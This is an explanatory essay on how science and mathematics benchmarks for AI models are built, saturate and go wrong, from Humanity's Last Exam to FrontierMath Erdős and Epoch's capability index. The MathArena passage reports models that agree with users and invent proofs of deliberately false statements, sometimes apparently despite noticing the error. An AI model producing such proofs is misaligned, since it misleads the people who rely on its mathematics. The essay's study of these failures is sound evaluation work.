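On a test of 198 questions, the gap between 93.6% and 94.3% is one or two answers. A model that scores 94.3% has missed about 11 questions. If 5% of the test is invalid, about ten questions have no sound answer, so the best models may differ mainly in how often they happen to match a faulty answer key.

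In May 2026, *Sanity Checks* still described Diamond as a meaningful way to tell the leading models apart, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed Diamond from its index of model intelligence on September 4, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". The test can still separate smaller or older models.

### A test made of questions that models failed

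The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. Its 2,500 public questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are in mathematics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. A language model judges whether each response matches the stored answer, so that equivalent answers such as "0.5" and "1/2" can both count.

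The makers describe the benchmark in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). Contributors competed for \$500,000 in prizes and could submit a question only if several frontier models failed it. For multiple-choice questions, this meant doing worse on average than random guessing. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the makers chose the public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting.

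Roughly four out of five attempts to write a question that the models of the time couldn't answer therefore failed, and the test contains only questions from the fifth that succeeded. Because of this selection, GPT-4o's score of 2.7% doesn't measure the share of expert questions in general that it could answer. The paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". It attributes the few correct answers to chance, since a model may fail a question during the filtering and then get it right later.

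As with Dynabench, the filter probably lowered the scores of the models used in it the most. In the earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, the highest of the early scores. OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, after the makers had collected the questions, so it is unlikely to have been used in the filter. It may also have been a better model, so its lead can't be attributed to the filter alone.

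The table shows scores from the makers' own runs. A table in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the May 2026 scores and credits them to Scale AI.

| Model | Date | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | All |
| o1 | Early 2025 | 8.0% | All |
| o3-mini | Early 2025 | 13.4% | Text only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | All |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | All |
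| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | All |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | All |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | All |

The filter exaggerates the first part of this rise. It can't explain the increase from 25.3% to 46.4%, because GPT-5 and the later models came out after the makers had finished filtering. However, the questions were public by then, so the makers list later models separately.

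In the makers' setup, a model receives the question and a standard prompt to reason before answering. Some developers also report scores for models that can search the web or run code. Those scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking as scores without these tools, because a model with web search may find the paper behind a question or a copy of the question with its answer.

Each model must also state its confidence in each answer. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 5% right has a calibration error of 85 points. GPT-4o's error was 89 points and GPT-5's was 50. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro got slightly fewer answers right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error was lower, at 38 points compared with 51.

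The paper's claim that more reasoning isn't always better is less convincing. When the makers grouped answers by length, accuracy rose up to about 16,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and then fell. But models tend to write more on harder questions, which could explain why the longest answers were less accurate. To find out whether extra reasoning itself lowers accuracy, the makers would have to give a model the same questions with different limits on length.

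### Wrong answers in the key

Questions that a strong model fails are more likely than others to be faulty, as with the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. HLE's filter kept only questions that models had failed, so it probably raised the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key.

Human reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

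That article covers an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

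FutureHouse had an interest in showing that its agent could find such errors, and a single contradicting paper doesn't prove an answer wrong, because the paper may be mistaken. The HLE makers ran their own check on a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on 18% of questions. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, so most of the gap between the two audits may come from how much disagreement each required. Even 18% is far above the error rates reported for GSM8K and MMLU.

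In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then tried the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes.

Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and the in-house experts chose between or combined their proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

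Only 27% of HLE's questions passed unchanged, but the answers to the other 73% are not necessarily all wrong. A flaw in a worked solution could send a question for revision even if its final answer was right. The "uncertain" group also includes questions in fields where the team thought it couldn't settle correctness objectively.

The score changes give a better estimate of how many questions were faulty. Eight models gained 7–10 percentage points on average on the revised test, and 30–40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the models answered the same set of questions before and after the revision, and their scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the questions were faulty (7/30 is 23% and 10/40 is 25%). That is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

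Even this estimate may be somewhat high. Models helped flag suspicious questions and suggested some of the repairs, so the revised answer key may lean towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

Zhai and colleagues also report a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or its stored answer. Such errors can distort the calibration figures, because a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the stored answer is wrong. This can't explain much of GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 points, but it could matter for recent models.

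The makers have since launched HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions, and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. They built HLE-Diamond with input from research communities and divided it evenly into reasoning and knowledge questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis tests models on HLE-Diamond without giving them tools.

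Scores on HLE-Diamond can't be added to the table above, because both the selection of questions and some of the questions themselves have changed. Of its 1,000 questions, 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't process images only the text of these questions, but still grades those models on all 1,000. If such a model answered every text-only question correctly, it would score 72.8%, plus credit for any image questions it answered correctly from the text alone.

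### Physics problems with hidden solutions

CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) takes more precautions against leaks and lucky guesses. More than 50 physicists wrote its unpublished problems, drawing on their own research. Epoch AI describes the problems as modeled on entry-level research projects. Each main problem, or challenge, has smaller checkpoint tasks that cover parts of the work. Epoch AI counts 71 challenges and about 190 checkpoints, while *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, the makers' 2026 conference abstract, gives 75 and 200.

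An answer is a number, a formula or a short Python function. A much simpler problem shows how the last two work. Suppose a pendulum of length $L$ swings through a moderate angle $\theta$, measured in radians from the vertical, and the task is to find its period including the first correction for the angle. The answer is

$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A model could write this formula in several equivalent ways, so the grader has to compare the mathematics instead of the text. If the answer is a function, a grader can run it on various lengths and angles and compare the results with the reference solution. A model that has forgotten the correction would pass for tiny angles but fail for larger ones. It also can't pick the right answer by elimination, as it might on GPQA.

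The benchmark's makers grade answers on their own server, so testers don't need the solutions, and Artificial Analysis counts the solutions as held-out. But the companies whose models are tested still receive the problems, as with any semi-private set.

In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.7%. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, raised this to 31.4% with software that splits a problem into parts and assigns them to separate agents. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) called this the best result on the leaderboard. The same software raised Kimi K2.6 from 8.0% to 21.4%. The test has about 70 problems, so each gain is roughly nine or ten more problems solved. The software didn't change either model's knowledge of physics, so some of their earlier failures must have come from how they organized the work.

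Version 2 of CritPt has 70 problems. When it launched, seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis still runs all 70, but its index uses only the other 40, which it calls the hard subset. It keeps the list of those 40 private.

Each of the seven models must therefore have scored at least 43% on the full version 2, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in April even with the extra software. This suggests rapid progress, unless the problems in version 2 are easier than the originals.

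For a model that always solves the 30 easier problems, a score of $h$ on the hard subset corresponds to a full score of

$$\frac{30 + 40h}{70}$$

A model that scores 25% on the hard subset would thus score 57% on the full set. The subset spreads out the scores but adds no new evidence about which of these models is better. For example, if one model solves four more problems than another, the gap is 5.7 points on the full set and 10 points on the hard subset. With only 40 problems, the standard error of a score can reach 8 points.

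This filter is milder than that of HLE, whose makers wanted questions that the models failed. Artificial Analysis dropped only problems that all seven models reliably solved. The hard subset can therefore include problems that six of the seven always get right, and a low score on it is more informative than GPT-4o's 2.7% on HLE. The filter does hide differences among weaker models, which might fail many of the 30 dropped problems.

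### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The hardest of its four levels, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on these problems in September 2026, or about 42 of the 43. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

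The scores of 5% and 97.6% aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of problems with different answer keys. An early model may have solved a problem and lost the point because the key was wrong. A fair comparison would require running the 2025 model on the corrected set under the same conditions, including tools and compute limits.

Errors in the answer key still can't account for most of the rise. If the 42% error rate also held for Tier 4, 21 of its 50 problems were faulty. Even if the best early model had solved all 21 and received no credit for them, its corrected score would have been below 50%. It probably solved only a few. The improvement over 14 months was therefore very large, although the difference between the two scores doesn't measure it accurately.

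The 42% is also a reason for caution about tests that seem far from saturated. In July 2025, no model came near the highest achievable score, so nobody needed to know whether it was 80% or 100%. Once models solve most of the problems, their repeated disagreements with the key help reviewers find likely errors, so answer keys may get the most scrutiny just before a test stops being useful.

### New questions from new theorems

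MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics, makes a new set of questions each month from papers just posted to arXiv, a public archive. It turns a result from a paper into a question by removing the answer. For example, if a paper proves that seven colors are enough for every network of a certain type, and that six aren't always enough, the question might be what the smallest sufficient number is.

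Taking questions from new papers is much cheaper than having professors write new problems, and the papers provide the answers. But a new paper may contain a mistake that no reviewer has found. Each question also has to include every assumption it needs from the paper, because leaving one out could change the answer. Papers usually include their main results in the abstract, so a model that can search the web might find the answer without doing any mathematics.

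MathArena's false-statement test checks whether a model will claim to prove something false, a weakness that ordinary questions miss. In the coloring example, a tester could change the theorem to "six colors are always enough" and tell the model to prove it. The model should answer that the statement is false, but one that tends to agree with users, or writes convincing mathematics without checking it, may invent a proof.

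Doroshenko's April 2026 digest lists Kimi K2.6 at 71.7% on the January set of ordinary questions and 15.6% on the March false-statement set, where it still ranked second of eight models. The two sets contain different questions, so the 56-point gap isn't a direct comparison of the two abilities. The scores do show that a model can often answer new research questions correctly and still accept most of the false claims put to it. Kimi may have detected signs of error in some of the claims and followed the instruction anyway. That would be a different fault from missing the error, but the proof would be just as misleading to a mathematician who relied on it.

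A third set, ARXIVLEAN, uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The best of six systems, Aristotle, scored 17.07% in March. That matches 7 solved problems out of 41, with a standard error of about 6 points. Monthly sets this small are better for spotting large changes than for ranking models with similar scores.

### Right answers and good reasoning

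A correct final answer is stronger evidence when it is hard to guess. A model has almost no chance of guessing a formula that holds for every input, so a correct CritPt solution shows that the model either derived the result or recalled it. Recall is less likely because the problems are unpublished, though some of the physics may exist elsewhere in another form.

Models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. HLE's contributors sometimes saw this happen, and its makers encouraged them to change those questions, for instance by adding answer options. This makes lucky answers rarer, but it doesn't check the reasoning behind the remaining correct answers. Lean can check the reasoning in a proof, but only for mathematics that someone has already translated into its formal language.

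A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because a dropped minus sign in the last step scores the same zero as a complete misunderstanding of the problem. Even a small error rate per step adds up over a long derivation. CritPt's checkpoints help show where a model fails. A model that passes most of them but fails the full challenge can probably solve the parts but not reliably combine them.

These tests also leave out much of a scientist's work, because someone else has already chosen the question, made sure it has an answer and supplied the information needed to find it. HLE prohibits open-ended questions. Its makers write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently. Researchers spend much of their time on problems that may have no solution yet, including open mathematical problems,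 or on questions that experts would answer differently.

They also have to recognize when a question is badly posed or the evidence is too weak to settle it. Of the tests described here, only MathArena's false-statement set gives a model points for rejecting the premise. Rejecting the premise may well have been the best response to several hundred of HLE's original questions, but it would have scored zero.

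## How can a test score scientific synthesis, which has no answer key?

Scientific synthesis means combining findings from many sources into a correct and useful account, hypothesis or result. Suppose one trial finds that a drug shortens an illness, while another finds no effect. A grader can look up the answer to a closed question, such as which enzyme the drug blocks. But two careful reviewers could read the same papers and reach different verdicts on why the trials disagree. One trial may have used a higher dose or enrolled sicker patients, or its result may have been luck. A new hypothesis is even harder to grade, because nobody yet knows whether it is true. To produce a result, a researcher also has to decide what evidence would settle the question and then collect it.

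Test makers have tried several substitutes for an answer key: discoveries published after the model's release, lists of criteria written by experts, output that a program can check, and proofs of open mathematical problems.

### Later discoveries as the key

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DBench-Bio, a benchmark that turns new biology papers into questions. Software collects abstracts from highly cited journals in 12 fields, taking only papers that entered PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, after the tested models' release. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, turns each abstract into a question and a short list of findings that serves as the answer. The model then rates each question for relevance, clarity and whether it concerns the paper's main finding, and the software discards questions that score too low.

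The team designed the process to produce a new edition every month. The first two, for December 2025 and January 2026, have 4,231 and 3,791 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 also grades the answers, from 1 (wrong or irrelevant) to 5 (a full match with the stored findings).

All 11 language models scored low. The GPT-5 family did best, and every model did worse in mathematical and computational biology. The reasoning models had scored above 90% on the biology part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models know established biology but struggle to derive anything new from it. They may be right, but no biologists took the test, so the low scores could also mean that nobody could work out the answers without doing the experiments.

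One question is how brusatol, a plant compound, inhibits stomach cancer. The stored answer is a five-step chain that begins when brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2 and promotes its breakdown. One model's answer was instead that brusatol suppresses NRF2, a protein that helps cells resist oxidative stress. Yang and colleagues class this as an error, but a drug can act in several ways, and the new paper doesn't show that the model's answer was false. The test can therefore mark down a sound hypothesis for differing from the one in that month's paper.

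It can also give credit for easy guesses. A model asked how brusatol inhibits cancer learns from the question that it does. Another question is how SYB-1, a pipefish protein, boosts immunity. The stored answer includes increases in nitric oxide and two inflammatory signaling proteins. A model predicted more nitric oxide and more inflammatory signals without having seen the finding, probably because many immune stimulants have these effects. It missed the metabolic pathway the researchers identified in the laboratory.

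Some of the knowledge isn't new either. One question asks how cancer cells evade the immune system, and the stored answer includes hiding the markers that immune cells recognize and producing PD-L1, a protein that restrains those cells. Both mechanisms were already well known, so the question probably came from a review article. New findings may also have circulated early. Yang and colleagues date each paper by when PubMed added it, which they consider closer to when it became public than the official publication date. But biologists often post a preprint months earlier. If a preprint appeared in March and PubMed added the journal version in December, a model with training data up to August could have seen the finding. Excluding review articles and searching for preprints would remove much of this problem.

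### How a rubric awards points

Experts can instead list what a good answer should contain. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark with a research track of 60 published questions, divided equally among physics, chemistry and biology. Forty-five scientists contributed questions from their own fields, and each question should take a researcher at least three to five hours. Every question has a 10-point rubric, and an answer passes with at least 7 points.

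One question asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in phthalocyanines, a family of dyes with ring-shaped molecules, affects the dyes' properties. An answer gets a full point for explaining that traditional synthesis forms the whole ring in one step, which gives chemists little control over those nitrogen positions. It gets half a point for mentioning limits of the traditional method without explaining the lack of control, and nothing for missing or misstating them. Other items cover the dye's light absorption and reactivity. An answer with full credit on five one-point items and half credit on three others scores 6.5 points, half a point short of passing.

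Because the score counts only answers that reach the pass mark, a model can outscore another that has a higher average. A model that gets 6.5 points on every question scores 0%, while a model that gets 10 points on a quarter of the questions and none on the rest scores 25%, although its average is only 2.5.

Two 2025 models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, shared the highest score on the research track, 25%. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on a separate track of short-answer problems in the style of science olympiads. The question writers had dropped or changed questions on which OpenAI's internal models did well, so the scores are probably biased against OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues didn't test any scientists, so it's unclear how far 25% is from expert performance.

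The instructions require the grading model to follow the rubric even if its own assessment is that the rubric is wrong. This keeps grading consistent, but a valid argument that the question's author didn't anticipate gets no credit. The sample rubrics also deduct no points for false statements outside the listed items, so a model can gain points by covering every standard topic, whether or not it identifies which ones matter.

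FrontierScience also supplies the problem and the necessary background, so a model doesn't have to find or weigh papers. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) lists it among benchmarks that grade neither the use of literature nor the write-up. The paper introduces a test built around complete physics projects, with rubrics that cover both.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing synthesis. A system receives information about a recent paper and must write its related-work section, which places the paper among earlier studies. The system searches for those studies, combines their findings and cites them. Automated measures score the text on knowledge synthesis, retrieval quality and verifiability (roughly, whether the citations support the claims), without a separate expert rubric for each paper. The team planned to release new papers every month.

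Suppose nine small studies report that a method works, and one large, careful study finds that it doesn't. A related-work section that cites all ten and summarizes each accurately should score well on retrieval and verifiability. But its readers mainly need to know why the large study should count for more, and a section that leaves this out could lose points only on the synthesis measure. The testers also have to block access to the original paper, or a system could copy its related-work section.

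### Does a model grade like an expert?

DBench-Bio and FrontierScience both use a language model to grade answers. Yang and colleagues also had three biology experts grade answers. Yang and colleagues estimate an 82% probability that the model's grades match two of the experts' grades at least as well as the third expert's grades do. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

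This is good evidence that the judge can compare an answer with the stored findings. It doesn't show that the stored findings are the only correct answer, because everyone graded against the same key. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the questions, filtered them, graded the answers and took the test. A modest preference for answers in its own style wouldn't show up in its overall agreement with experts.

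There is less evidence that model grades match human grades on FrontierScience. Question writers had to ensure that the two differed by no more than half a point, and Wang and colleagues report no meaningful difference but give no measured rate of agreement. A half-point difference can also turn a pass into a fail for an answer near the pass mark.

Rubric writers can catch some problems before anyone uses the scores. For *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, one AI researcher drafted each rubric and set the weights, and another reviewed it. The team then tried the rubrics on sample answers and revised the items that caused problems. The team also compared automated grades with expert judgments.

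### Work that a program can check

A scientific analysis often ends in a number or a file, which a program can check. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 applies Terminal-Bench's approach, described earlier for coding, to 70 tasks in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. Research labs contribute procedures from their own work, according to Snorkel AI's call for contributions, *Terminal-Bench Science*.

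Suppose an agent receives measurements of a star's brightness and has to find the time between a planet's passes in front of it. The checker could accept any period within 0.1% of the known value. An agent that did most of the analysis correctly but missed every second dip in brightness would report twice the true period and fail. If the star were famous, an agent that remembered the published period could pass without analyzing the data.

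GPT-6 Astra leads Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard with 68.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 40%. Running each of the top two models cost nearly \$5,000. The three scores correspond to 143, 133 and 84 successes in 210 attempts, which suggests three attempts per task. As with Terminal-Bench 4.0, the published margins (a little over 3 points) understate the uncertainty, and Astra's standard error could be as high as 5.6 points. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore too small to show that it is better, but both are clearly ahead of Fable 5.1.

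The Terminal-Bench team hoped frontier models would solve only 10–20% of the tasks at release. The best model in the mathematical sciences already scored 33.3% at release, and Astra's score suggests this version may not stay difficult for long. The team plans regular releases that add tasks and retire those that agents have mastered or that prove underspecified.

The team excluded literature review and forming hypotheses because it wants to encourage reliable assistants rather than replacements for scientists. A high score therefore shows that an agent can carry out an analysis once a scientist has decided what to analyze and how to recognize a correct result.

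### Problems that nobody has solved

Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures from that catalog. Bloom chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, which checks proofs automatically, so scoring doesn't require a stored solution.

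The first problem in the catalog concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. For a set of $n$ numbers with largest member $N$, Erdős conjectured that there is a fixed positive constant $c$ such that

$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n$$

however large the set. GPT-6 Astra proved that there is no such constant, which settled a question from 1931.

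That proof doesn't count towards Astra's official score because it cost \$405, and each conjecture had a limit of \$300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the answers are known.

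Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Counting every attempt, the model solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | \$405 and \$1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | \$47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | \$154–249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$363 |
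| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | \$617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing cost of all the attempts at over \$220,000, or about \$44,000 per solved conjecture. The official run cost roughly \$20,000, about \$10,000 for each of its two solutions. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Extra attempts helped with a few problems, but most remained unsolved at these budgets.

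According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. To limit contamination, Epoch AI proposes excluding problems solved before a model's training cutoff, which would leave 51 problems for a model trained on all 17 solutions. Astra necessarily scores zero on those 51, because every problem it solved has been excluded. The smaller set could still show whether a newer model makes progress, but not how much better it is than Astra.

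A valid proof needn't contain an important new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a small change to a known method may solve a famous problem. Counting solved conjectures can also exaggerate an achievement. One problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three and could add 4.4 points, more than Astra's entire score.

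But a model gets no credit for a correct proof that it can't write in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a model weighs conflicting studies, because pure mathematics involves little of that work. The benchmark also supplies the questions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is the harder part.

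### Experts reviewing a complete paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, graded whole research projects instead. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed from what a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 in model credits and access to graphics processors to write their own papers on the same questions. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

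The agents surveyed the literature and did all of the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software. The reviewers were impressed by the literature surveys and had hypotheses similar to the agents' first ones, but they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

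The agents tested good ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too early. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half their model credits unspent.

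This work might have scored much higher on a rubric, which could give points for the literature survey, the working code and the honest reporting of negative results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The papers failed mainly because the evidence couldn't support their conclusions, and a reviewer who judges the paper as a whole can treat that flaw as decisive.

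AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review, although one outside review tool did for early drafts. But the agents' program listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The program's agreement with the experts is also weak evidence that it can judge research, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have agreed just as well.

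Expert reviewers can be wrong too. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Ordinary blind review would remove some of that bias, but blind review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Outsiders can check the reviewers' specific objections to one of the two AI-written papers, which the researchers have released with its records. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference could have rejected them without review.

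Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. When one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures occurred, so they weren't unique to Opus 4.8. The experiments didn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

Reviews of this depth take experts days, which limits how many projects anyone can grade. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tries to make such reviews easier to repeat. Ten scientists contributed 15 open problems. An agent receives a published paper and has to research and write a follow-up, which graders then assess using rubrics that scientists have checked. Such a rubric could make some flaws disqualifying, as FrontierCode does for software. A paper whose conclusion goes far beyond its evidence would then fail, however good its code and literature survey are.

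## How are many tests combined into one number?

Someone choosing a model, or following AI over several years, may not want dozens of separate scores. An index combines many tests into one number, but those tests also saturate and have to be replaced. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on its Intelligence Index in August 2026 and 51 in September. The score fell because the company had replaced some of the tests with harder ones, not because the model had got worse. The two scores are on different scales, and there is no formula for converting between them.

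### One scale for models and tests

Epoch AI tries to work out the conversion. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. They give each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

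A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. On a test with a steep slope, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the test saturates quickly. The formula resembles the Rasch model that LiveXiv uses, but it adds the slope and uses a model's average score on a whole test instead of its answers to single questions.

The same model can score very differently on different tests because some are harder than others. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of mock math competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 142.0 at its medium setting.

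Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. This fit doesn't fully determine the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

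### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose an old model and a new model have never taken the same test, but a third model has taken both of their tests.

| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 73% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and let Old's ability be 0. Old scored 50% on the older test, so that test's difficulty is also 0. Middle scored 73% on the same test, which puts Middle's ability at 1. Middle scored only 27% on the newer test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Middle's ability, at 2. New scored 50% on the newer test, so its ability is also 2. The formula predicts that Old would score 12% on the newer test and that New would score 88% on the older one.

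The result depends on the slopes. If the newer test had a slope of 2, Middle's 27% would put the test's difficulty at 1.5, and New's ability would also fall to 1.5. One shared model isn't enough to estimate both slopes and difficulties, and Ho and colleagues leave out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

An error in one estimate also affects later estimates in the chain. Suppose Middle's training data included some of the older test, and Middle would otherwise have scored 62%. Without the leak, Middle's ability would be about 0.5, the newer test's difficulty 1.5 and New's ability 1.5. The leak would have raised New's estimate by half a unit even though New never took the leaked test.

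Linking relies on what the manual for Stata, a statistics program, calls invariance. If the statistical model fits exactly, a person's estimated ability should be the same whichever questions they answer, apart from sampling error. AI models' scores don't fit exactly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A Claude model's estimated ability would therefore depend partly on how many coding tests it had taken. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores, which is good for a method that describes each model with one number.

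### Progress since 2024

On this scale, the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A gain of that size would take about three years at the earlier pace and about a year and a half at the later one.

The evidence for this acceleration is decent but not conclusive. The ratio of the two rates is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration. When they applied their method to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. But METR found a similar change in 2024 using a different measure, the length of task, in the time it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

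Reasoning models probably explain much of the faster progress. Every model that set a new ECI record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, although the estimated turning point comes a few months before the first of them. Epoch AI later estimated the rise at about 14 points a year on the public scale between September 2024 and September 2026. Models now also hold first place for less time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months.

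### How far to trust the scale

Epoch AI warns that only the differences between models' ECI values are informative. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ and argues that no current measure has equal steps. I think this objection is right, and it matters more for the trend than for the ranking, because stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster but leave the models in the same order.

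Adding new results can shift a model's value even if its own scores haven't changed, because Epoch AI recalculates everything together. Very new tests may also look harder than they are, because most models score near zero on them at first.

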